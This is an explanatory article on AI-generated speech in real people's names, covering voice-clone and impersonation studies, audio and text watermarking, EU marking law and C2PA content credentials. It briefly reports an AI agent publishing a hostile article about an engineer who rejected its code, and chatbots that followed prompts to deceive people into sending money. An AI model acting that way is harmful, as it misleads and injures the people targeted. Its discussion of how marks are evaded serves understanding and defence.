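# Marking and labelling AI-generated speech attributed to real people

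## Machine-made speech in a real person's name

Attributed speech means spoken or written words presented to an audience as those of an identifiable real person. Forgers have produced false examples since at least the Middle Ages, which took some skill. Generative AI, software that learns from large collections of text or recordings to produce new material of the same kind, has removed most of the need for that skill. Commercial services can copy a voice for a few dollars a month, and a chatbot can answer in the manner of a named politician. Proposed responses range from putting hidden signals in machine output to relying on existing fraud and defamation laws.

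The best-known form is the voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and a magician made the audio for $150 with the cloning service ElevenLabs (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*). Kramer was fined $6 million.

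In first-person impersonation, a model speaks or writes as "I" in the name of a real person. This can be done in text alone, without imitating the person's voice. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions that the audience had asked panellists on the BBC programme *Question Time*. They gave these to a language model with the opening paragraph of a panellist's Wikipedia article and told it to reply as that panellist in about 200 words. The model produced a usable answer every time.

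AI-generated speech can also be a short invented quotation inside someone else's text. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected an AI agent's code and then been the subject of a hostile article by the agent. Shambaugh pointed out that some of its quotations were not his, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, and the site withdrew the story two days later. In a note that appears in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The site dismissed the reporter. Its policy already required clear labels on AI-generated material, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The site attributed invented words to Shambaugh, apparently through carelessness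 with the tool rather than a plan to deceive.

A chatbot that poses as a real person can also hold a conversation. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested such chatbots of 12 people by having 114 of their acquaintances hold three-minute text conversations, sometimes with the person and sometimes with the machine. The best version was a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, trained further on the person's message history and given a store of their memories. It passed as the person in 44% of its conversations. The real people were accepted as themselves in 71% of theirs, so friends and relatives who knew they might be talking to a machine often doubted the real person. This was a laboratory study, but the training cost less than $5, and every model tested followed prompts to deceive, for example by inventing an emergency and asking for money.

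### Two questions

In public debate about these cases, people often confuse whether a machine made the speech with whether the person said or authorised it. Four cases show that the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other.

| | The person said or authorised it | The person did neither |
|---|---|---|
| **No machine made it** | A genuine recording of a politician's speech | A human impressionist who passes as the politician on the telephone |
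| **A machine made it** | A patient's banked voice, speaking the words the patient types | The Biden call of January 2024 |

A patient who expects to lose the power of speech can record, or bank, voice samples in advance, and a device can later speak in a clone of that voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, count such personalised devices among the benefits of voice cloning. Everything the device says is synthetic speech, but it is still the patient's own statement. Likewise, a chatbot's draft becomes a minister's own statement when the minister reads it through and signs it.

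People also impersonate others without AI. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites the criminal cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. Machines may now imitate voices better than people do. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), Matthew Groh and colleagues found in 2024 that people had more trouble spotting fake political speeches when the voice was synthetic than when it was a voice actor's.

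A recording may be genuine except for a few synthetic words that someone has spliced in. An actor may license their voice to a company without seeing the script, and so authorise the clone but not the words it speaks. Whether the person authorised the words matters more to that person, and to most listeners, than whether a machine produced them. Machine production gets more attention because software can sometimes detect it from the audio file alone, whereas consent can't be determined that way.

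A mark is a machine-readable signal that AI made or altered some content, and people cannot perceive it unaided. A watermark is a mark that the generating system embeds in the sound itself or in a text's choice of words. Finding a watermark is evidence that a machine was involved, but it is not evidence about consent, since a patient's speech device and a fraudster's laptop could leave the same trace. The absence of a watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one.

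A detector is software that tests content for a mark or, where there is no mark, for traces of synthesis. It too addresses only the first question, and it is sometimes wrong. Its false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked. A label is a visible or audible notice, such as a caption or a spoken announcement, that AI made or altered the content. An accurate label answers the first question, but it addresses the second only if its writer adds a line about permission.

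Content credentials come closest to showing whether a speaker stands behind the words attributed to them. A credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file as metadata under an industry standard called C2PA. The record can show whether the audio was recorded with a microphone or generated by a machine, and the signature links the record to its signer. If the signer is the speaker or the speaker's office, the audience has good reason to think that the speaker stands behind the words. A signature from the maker of the recording device does not give that assurance, because the device may have recorded an impressionist.

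### What listeners can tell by ear

Marking and labelling are needed largely because people often cannot hear the difference between a cloned voice and the real one. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and tested 604 listeners in two experiments. In one, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were synthetic. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same" in 11% of trials, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to every pair.

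The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. The clips averaged about five seconds. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to classify, which led Barrington and colleagues to suggest that a suspicious listener keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. They also warn that their figures may overstate how well people do in real life, since a person who answers the phone is not usually listening for artefacts.

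In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, each with 50 listeners, one group called 58% of voice clones and 62% of real voices human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had removed breaths and clicks from all the recordings, including the real ones, which probably made the task harder. A separate group heard the same real recordings among generic synthetic voices, which copy nobody and sound less convincing, and called 81% of the real recordings human. The more convincing clones had made the first group more likely to doubt real voices.

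The largest study so far, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game, with fakes from 138 speech systems, and compared them with a 2021 round of the game with 472 players. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on fakes held steady partly because the collection included many older systems. Players caught only 61.3% of clips from commercial services, the kind a fraudster would most likely use. The researchers' own detector scored 94.5% overall, though such software often does worse on speech from systems that were not in its training data.

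Müller and Choong interpret the fall in accuracy on genuine speech as growing distrust. That is plausible and fits the experiments with clones, but the players chose to take part, and some of the drop may be due to the real clips used in 2026, which came partly from newer collections. Some of the fakes were not clones of a known person. One of the two researchers also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

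Results from smaller studies vary widely around these figures. In many of them, human accuracy on voice clones was between 60% and 80%, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), with a low of 16% for recordings that mix real and synthetic speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. That figure deserves little weight by itself because the sample was tiny and the synthetic voices were generic.

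Practice helps a little at best. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers listen to about 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI. The training changed their brain responses to the two kinds of speech but hardly improved their answers. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who learned after every clip whether it was real, averaged 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen. People don't get that feedback during a phone call. An unaided listener may beat chance on a short clip, but not by enough to rely on when a caller asks for money.

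### What readers can tell from text

Readers of text can't hear an accent or breathing, so they have to judge by how plausible the words are. To test how well this works, Herbold and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 948 British adults in June 2024. They used 520 real answers from 112 *Question Time* panellists, half of them politicians, and 520 answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written in the same people's names. The participants believed everything came from the programme.

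Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the machine's answers as more authentic than the real ones, with an effect size of d = 0.66. (The measure d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings; 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium.) When participants saw real and machine answers side by side, the gap shrank to 0.22, still in the machine's favour. Real answers scored lower when shown under a random other person's name, so participants did not accept every answer as authentic. They judged about half of the machine's answers to differ in content from the originals, but this made no notable difference to how authentic the answers seemed, so the machine's success did not depend on matching what the panellists really said.

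The result reported in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) has limits. The originals were transcripts of people talking under pressure in a television debate, often saying "I think", while the model wrote orderly prose that echoed the wording of the question. Some participants may have taken polish for authenticity. The survey also measured whether an answer seemed likely to come from the speaker, which is an easier test than fooling a colleague or a spouse. Still, the result undermines the hope that false words will sound wrong to the public. The model tested was long out of date by the time the work appeared in a journal.

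Later findings depend on whether people or software do the judging. Gupta and Ishihara asked six recent models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing, and measured the results with software that places texts by the same author close together. Most of the models failed to match the reviewers' style. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) had already shown that models struggled to imitate the style of everyday authors from only a few examples.

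Human readers miss differences that the software can detect. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, and articles from small open-weight models were as hard to identify as those from a large commercial one. The study did not involve named speakers, so it addresses only the first question. Together with the *Question Time* experiment, it suggests that an analyst with software and enough of someone's writing might expose a forgery that the public would accept. A one-line quotation is probably too short even for the analyst to assess. In the Ars Technica case, the man to whom the words were attributed prompted the correction.

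There are five competing views on how to handle AI-generated speech in a real person's name. Some people want companies to mark speech when their systems generate it, so that software can recognise it later. Others would authenticate genuine speech and treat speech without proof of authenticity as more suspect. A third group gives priority to informing the audience through labels that people can see or hear. A stricter view is that models should refuse to generate speech in a real person's name unless that person consents or the speech is labelled. Opponents of compulsory labels would rely on existing law, and doubt that the harm so far is large enough to justify more.

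## The case for marking speech when it is generated

A company whose system generates a clip of speech knows that the clip is synthetic. Once someone posts the clip or plays it over the phone, listeners cannot be sure. Supporters of marking want the company to embed this information in the sound or text itself, so that software can recover it later. People would then not have to identify synthetic speech by ear, which matters because listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues recognised only about six clones in ten.

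A watermark also goes into every output without any judgement about content, whether the user is a fraudster, a comedian or a patient typing into a speech device. By contrast, a model that refuses to imitate a senator has to distinguish fraud from satire, and a caption appears only if somebody chooses to write it. Watermarking covers people who do not know they have anything to declare, such as the Ars Technica reporter, who apparently took invented quotations for real ones. Honest users lose little because people cannot perceive the mark, so the patient's family hear a familiar voice without a warning before each sentence.

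A mark gives an impersonated person evidence beyond their own word that a clip was generated. Without one, the victim of a voice clone can only deny having spoken, as a guilty speaker would. Detecting the mark also indicates which company's system made the clip, and that company may know who generated it. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that ElevenLabs can trace content back to the user who generated it.

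The only technical test for unmarked audio is software that looks for traces of synthesis. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts, describes this kind of detection as too immature to meet the law's standards. Watermarks are easier to detect because engineers design the signal to be found. Engineers can also estimate in advance how often unmarked content will match the signal by chance.

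The European Union's legislators adopted this view in the AI Act of 2024, which makes marking compulsory. Google DeepMind, which builds much of the technology, puts SynthID watermarks in images, video, sound and text. According to its *Google SynthID*, the watermarks are meant to help people identify content that AI has generated or altered. The European Commission reports that 103 organisations had signed the part of the code that deals with marking by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

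Some signatories had reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, supports transparency but warns that adding rules while the technology is still changing could work against Europe's aim of simplification. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

The recent history of text watermarks is a good argument for making marking compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found in November 2025 that Google watermarked its models' text and OpenAI did not, and found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI already had a method but had not released it, partly because people could tamper with the marks and partly because it feared a stigma on non-native English speakers who use AI to write. A company that is alone in marking its text also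 gives some customers a reason to switch to a rival. Within a year of that survey, with the law in force, Anthropic had begun marking text and OpenAI had announced that it would.

### How an audio watermark works

AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta released in 2024, is a well-documented early design for marking speech. It consists of two neural networks, an embedder and a detector, trained together.

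The embedder takes a finished recording and computes a very faint sound of the same length. Adding the two together gives the marked recording. The faint sound differs between recordings because the embedder fits it to the speech, making it stronger where the speech is loud enough to cover it.

AudioSeal's detector scores every sample of any recording, 16,000 per second, for how likely it is to carry the mark. A run of high scores shows where the marked sound begins and ends. This helps with one of the harder cases, in which someone splices a few cloned words into a genuine recording. A detector that scored only the file as a whole might miss those words, while AudioSeal's can locate the second in which they occur.

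The mark has to survive ordinary changes to a file, such as saving it in another format. During training, the researchers therefore damaged the marked sound before it reached the detector, for example with noise, echo, filtering and resampling. They also replaced stretches of marked sound with unmarked sound, so that the detector had to find the boundaries. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusted both networks to make the mark harder to hear and the detector's scores more accurate. Over many rounds, the embedder learned to put its signal where ordinary damage leaves it intact.

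AudioSeal can also embed a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values. A provider could use the message to record which version of its model made the clip. The message is separate from the detection score, so a damaged clip may still test positive even if its message is unreadable.

Voice companies began to use watermarks on a large scale in 2026, and several chose SynthID. ElevenLabs started with free users' text-to-speech clips. According to its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, it planned to extend the watermark during July to all subscribers and all audio products, including dubbing. Supported audio from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API has carried SynthID since 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) confirms that this includes ChatGPT's spoken replies. Massin also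 names Apple, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners in SynthID.

Fletcher describes the ElevenLabs version as a hidden pattern of sound, different for each file, that survives trimming, compression and changes of speed. In the company's own tests, it caused no delay or audible loss of quality and had a high detection rate and a low false positive rate, though Fletcher gives no figures for either rate.

Anyone can check a clip for free. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* looks for the watermark first and, if there is none, uses an older program that analyses only the sound. OpenAI runs a public checking page, and Google lets users upload a clip to its Gemini chatbot and ask whether it is AI-generated. These tools don't help with older fakes. Audio that ElevenLabs customers made before June 2026 has no SynthID watermark, so the cloned Biden call of January 2024 would not test positive. If Kramer's magician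 had made the same audio in the autumn of 2026, a voter with a recording of the call could have checked it with the free detector, provided that the watermark had survived the telephone line.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark relies on a language model often having several equally good ways to continue, because written words have no background in which to hide a faint signal. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them.

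With a watermark, a formula generates the random number from the provider's secret key and the few words that come before. The number looks random to anyone without the key. With the key, the provider can run the formula again on a finished text and check whether the word choices agree with it more often than chance would explain. The pattern is in the words themselves, not in hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022.

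Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word through a small knockout tournament. In its simplest form, the system draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. A formula scores each candidate 0 or 1 based on a key, the preceding words and the candidate itself. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The full method adds further rounds, with new scores in each.

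If the model is equally likely to draw "overcast" or "grey", the two draws produce the same word half the time, and that word scores 1 with probability 0.5. When the draws differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, so its probability of scoring 1 is 0.75. On average, the chosen word scores 1 with probability 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, and the watermark is this small difference repeated over many words.

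The example also shows that the method fails when only one continuation is right, because the two draws then always agree and the probability stays at 0.5. Anthropic cites the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which "Mathematica" has to follow "Principia". The same is true of sums and most computer code. A false quotation full of names, dates and places will hold less of a watermark than a vague one of the same length.

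Readers should not notice the watermark. The formula favours "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, so over many texts each word appears as often as it would without the watermark. Anthropic reports two tests by Google DeepMind that support this. In one, some Gemini users received watermarked answers, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those of other users. In the other, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Google DeepMind developed the method it was testing, though the reasoning behind the tests is easy to check.

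A subtler drawback of marking is that it can reduce variety. In some designs the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a user who asks for five versions of a sentence may get much the same one each time. OpenAI's textGrain, published on 5 October 2026, leaves part of the choice to chance. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, explained the idea in an interview reported by Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, the two words remain equally likely, and under any one key the less favoured word can still appear. A larger tilt makes the mark easier to find but restricts the model's choice of words more, and textGrain limits the total restriction.

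Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. Every Claude model launched since 2 August has carried it worldwide, because the company has no durable way to apply it by region. Anthropic acknowledges that short passages give the detector too little text to work with and that a complete rewrite removes the mark. If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the user's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. The key detects only Claude's text, so a forgery written with another company's model tests negative. Anthropic also says that its test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

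Anthropic has been less open about error rates. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that the company had published nothing on false positives or false negatives, and argued that an editor needs those numbers to decide how much weight to give a result.

### How many words a test needs

The difficulty with short passages is arithmetic. In a hypothetical example that does not describe any company's product, each word scores 1 with probability 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.6 in marked text. A detector adds up the scores over *n* words.

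Unmarked text will score about 0.5*n*, with a standard deviation (the usual size of chance variation) of 0.5√*n*. Marked text will score about 0.6*n*, which is 0.1*n* more. Dividing this surplus by the standard deviation gives the expected z-score, the distance of the marked text from chance:

z = 0.1*n* ÷ 0.5√*n* = 0.2√*n*

The surplus grows in proportion to the number of words, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Longer passages are therefore easier to test, but doubling the z-score takes four times as many words. The last column of the table shows how many marked passages a detector would catch if it were set to wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked passages.

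| Length of passage | Expected z-score | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 1.0 | about 7% |
| 200 words | 2.8 | about 70% |
| 400 words | 4.0 | about 95% |

Actual products perform at roughly this level. Fan reports that under ideal conditions, at the same 1% target for false positives, textGrain caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 400 tokens make about 300 English words.) Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a much stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Each company ran its own tests, so the figures do not show whose method is better.

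A one-sentence invented quotation is therefore too short to test. In the illustration, a marked sentence of 25 words would typically score 15, and about one in five unmarked sentences of that length would score at least as high by chance. Testing the whole article would be even less effective. If a journalist wrote the rest of an 800-word story, the 25 generated words would raise the story's expected z-score by less than 0.2. To reach a z-score of 4 within 25 words, each word would have to score 1 with probability 0.9, but the two-candidate tournament cannot raise that probability above 0.75. Extra rounds add evidence per word, but only where the model had a real choice of words.

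The made-up *Question Time* answers in the study by Herbold and colleagues are about 200 words long, which puts them in the middle of the table. A detector would probably catch most such answers but miss many. A chatbot that poses as someone's friend writes messages of a line or two, which are too short to test individually. An investigator with the whole conversation could in principle add up the scores, since twenty messages of twenty words contain as many words as one 400-word passage.

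Sound is much better suited to marking than text. At AudioSeal's sampling rate, a five-second clip has 80,000 samples. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, so that number cannot simply be put into the formula, but a spoken sentence still gives a detector far more material than the same sentence in print. Marking therefore works better against voice clones than against invented quotations, the form of false speech that takes the least effort to produce and spread.

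### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on the synthetic sound, images, video and text that their systems produce, so that software can tell that AI made or altered it. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) lists exceptions for systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and for certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

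The voluntary code of practice turns this general duty into specific steps. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must satisfy national authorities that their own methods are adequate. ElevenLabs, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's November list of signatories, but they must still obey Article 50(2) if they supply their systems in the EU. ElevenLabs has adopted SynthID despite not being on the list.

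Under Section 1 of the code, sound, images and video should carry both signed metadata, such as content credentials, and a watermark within the content. Each makes up for the other's weaknesses, since metadata can hold more detail than a watermark but often disappears when someone converts or uploads the file.

Text in a PDF, a Word document or a web page also needs both layers. Free text, such as text pasted into an email or a post, cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts very short text and requires a watermark in free text longer than 200 tokens, although, according to the code, the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text. The illustrative table suggests that this threshold is sensible, but it excludes most social media posts, text messages and single quotations from the duty.

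Providers may also log what their systems produce, which the code suggests could suit text. A log could work where a watermark can't, because a search for one distinctive sentence might find the output in which it first appeared. However, the provider would have to store everything the system has written for anyone. The code attaches privacy conditions to logging and does not accept it as a substitute for marking.

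A hidden mark is useless to people who cannot test for it, so the code also has rules for detectors. Providers must offer detection free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. If the public may come across the content, the detector must be open to the public. Users can ask for a digitally signed result with the time of the test and a hash, a short code computed from the file that ties the result to that exact file. An impersonated politician could give this signed result to a court or a broadcaster.

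The code allows providers to restrict detection of free text to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead the public. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic offers its text detector to organisations of these kinds and to some businesses that need to check their own output (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI also began by giving access to researchers. A private person who finds a false letter circulating under their name is not among these experts, and would have to persuade one of them to check it. The argument that marking gives victims evidence is therefore much stronger for voices than for text.

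Ball (2026) makes the broader complaint in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can comply in full while a person who receives marked content in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Supporters of marking can reply that the Act has separate rules for telling the audience, and that a mark lets platforms find the content that needs a notice.

At present, a suspicious listener may have to try several detectors. OpenAI says its tool does not detect content from other companies' models, so a negative result does not rule out those models. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They may adopt a common method that sends each query to the right detector, embed a publicly readable pointer to the right detector in the content, build a shared detector that any signatory can join, or propose an equivalent. Until one of these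 is running, the system works best for people who already suspect a particular company's product.

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, and that deadline passed without another postponement. Jarovsky and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day that the duty had taken effect. Mistral published its watermark on the same date. By 3 December, Anthropic listed text watermarks on models as old as Claude Opus 3, but warned that the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses its words.

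OpenAI's approach is narrower. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark, it promised to mark ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks and let business customers who use its API choose whether to mark theirs. A forger in Ohio who writes a false statement with ChatGPT may therefore produce unmarked text, even if the statement concerns a European minister and circulates in Europe.

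### What a positive result proves

A detected mark shows which company's system helped produce the content, but not whether the person said or authorised the words.

Translation is the clearest example. If a minister gives a speech in Estonian and an aide uses Claude to translate it into English, the statement is still the minister's. But Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a watermark, as Anthropic confirms. The same happens when a broadcaster dubs a genuine interview using a clone of the guest's voice, since ElevenLabs included dubbing in its watermarking plan. To discredit either speaker, an opponent could truthfully say that the text or recording had tested positive for AI.

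Press offices may often face this problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could leave an AI watermark in a human draft. Anthropic's explanation two days later narrowed the concern, because light proofreading leaves few of the model's words in the text. A translation or thorough redraft would still test positive for the watermark, even if the person named at the top had approved every line.

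How much a mark proves therefore depends on how the publisher presents the content. The Biden call was presented as the president speaking, so a watermark would have contradicted it directly, and the White House would only have had to add that it had not used a clone. The same applies to a supposed secret recording of a politician on the telephone, because it is presented as the politician's live voice. A written statement does not imply anything about how it was produced, so even if it is marked, a reporter who wants to know whether a minister stands behind it still has to ask the minister.

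## The case for authenticating genuine speech

Supporters of authentication would attach a digital signature to genuine speech, because the people who make it have more reason to cooperate than forgers do. A minister, a newsroom or a company announcing its results has a reputation to protect and therefore a reason to prove that its recordings are genuine, even before anyone questions them. Forgers have every reason to leave their fakes unmarked, and they can look for a generator that adds no watermark. To pass off a fake as a signed recording, they would have to forge the signature, which is practically impossible without the signer's secret key.

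Signatures also work in several cases where watermarks fail. A human impressionist cannot sign as the president, and a signature protects a single sentence just as well as a long speech. If a minister signs the English translation of a speech, readers can see that the minister approved the text even if it carries Claude's watermark.

### How a content credential works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. A content credential begins with statements about the file, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls assertions. The recording or editing software writes them. According to C2PA's guidance for developers, they must state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and what kind of source the content came from. Other assertions can name the device or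 list the edits.

Next, the software ties these statements to the recording with a hash, a short code that identifies one exact file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code with about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Changing one bit of the recording gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second recording with the same code. The software leaves the credential out of the calculation because adding it to the file would otherwise change the hash.

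The software then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short record called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. This one signature protects all the assertions, because if someone edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim to match, the signature check fails.

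A public key is only a number, so the credential also contains a certificate, in which a certificate authority states whose key it is. Because a forger could set up a fake authority, checking software consults a list of authorities that C2PA accepts. A second list covers the services that time-stamp signatures (C2PA, 2025). The time-stamp shows that the signer's certificate was valid on the day of signing, so a listener can still check a speech years after the certificate has expired.

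Following C2PA's list of checks, the listener's software first tests the signature and the time-stamp, then checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate. Next, it compares the assertions with their hashes and examines the records of any earlier files that went into the recording. Finally, it computes the recording's hash and compares it with the signed hash.

The signature on the claim usually belongs to a device or software rather than to the speaker. A companion specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add a second signature. They sign a list of chosen assertions, including the one that identifies the file, and can state their relationship to the file.

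Because files easily lose their metadata, the standard offers two ways to recover a lost credential from a copy the publisher keeps in an online database. The publisher can embed a watermark in the recording that holds the copy's reference number, or the database can store a fingerprint of the recording, a code based on how it sounds that changes little under compression. In this use, the watermark leads a listener to the record of a genuine speech and does not indicate that AI was used.

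A watermark or fingerprint that tolerates compression may also tolerate one altered sentence, so someone checking a doctored copy could recover the genuine credential. The exact hash cannot show whether the speech was altered, because compression alone would change the hash. A careful checker would offer the signed original for comparison without vouching for the copy.

### A worked example

Suppose a transport minister gives a 20-minute speech. The minister's office records it, adds its own identity signature and publishes the file. A broadcaster cuts a 40-second clip, and its editing software opens the signed speech, logs the cut and signs the result. C2PA requires software to preserve the earlier history and add each change to it, so the clip carries both the office's record and the broadcaster's. A third party then replaces one sentence in the clip with cloned speech, so that the minister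 appears to announce a fuel tax.

| File | What a checker reports |
|---|---|
| The full speech | The credential is valid. The sound came from a microphone, nothing has changed since signing, and the minister's office vouches for it. |
| The broadcaster's clip | The credential is valid. The broadcaster cut the clip from the office's recording, whose own record is intact. |
| The altered clip with the old credential still attached | The credential is invalid, because the sound does not match the signed hash. |
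| The altered clip with a new signature from a home-made certificate | The signature matches the file, but no recognised authority vouches for the signer. |
| The altered clip without any credential | There is nothing to check. |

In the second row, the listener has to trust the broadcaster's signed statement that it only shortened the recording, because the clip does not contain the full speech and the checker cannot recompute the original hash without it. Anyone who doubts the statement can compare the clip with the version on the minister's website.

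The invalid credential in the third row proves that the clip was changed, but not which sentence changed or whether the change mattered. Saving the clip in another format would produce the same warning. A sensible forger would therefore remove the credential, as in the last row, which takes no skill.

### What a missing credential means

Whether that forger succeeds depends on how many genuine recordings carry credentials. Suppose that 90% of the recordings of the minister in circulation are genuine, that no fake has a valid credential, and that a share *s* of the genuine recordings reach listeners with theirs intact. The probability that a recording without a credential is genuine is then:

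0.9(1 − *s*) ÷ [0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1]

If only 5% of genuine speeches are signed, an unsigned speech is 90% likely to be genuine, practically the same as before the listener checked. If 95% are signed, that probability falls to 31%, and a missing credential becomes a serious warning. Ministers who adopt signing early therefore help listeners confirm their speeches, but they do little to expose fakes until signing is the norm.

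Platforms affect the result as much as speakers do. If 95% of genuine recordings start out with a credential and platforms remove half of those credentials, then *s*, the share of genuine recordings that still have one, is only 47.5%. A recording without a credential is then still 83% likely to be genuine.

If authentication succeeded, listeners would learn to suspect recordings without credentials, but nearly a third of those recordings are genuine even when *s* is 95%. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Arosha Bandara of the Open University, who studies AI labels, described the extreme version as a dystopia in which people must mistrust all photography and video until someone authenticates it.

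### What platforms do with credentials

The Post's reporters tested the standard by generating a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirming that the file had a content credential naming OpenAI, and posting it to eight large social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed users any notice, in a description they had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. A platform that strips metadata from every upload would also remove the credential from a signed recording of a minister's real speech.

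The online publication Indicator tested labels on a larger scale in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

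When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, every platform but Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures began with the generators, since Meta did not appear to attach credentials to the output of its own AI site. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The system can evidently work when both the generator and the platform support it.

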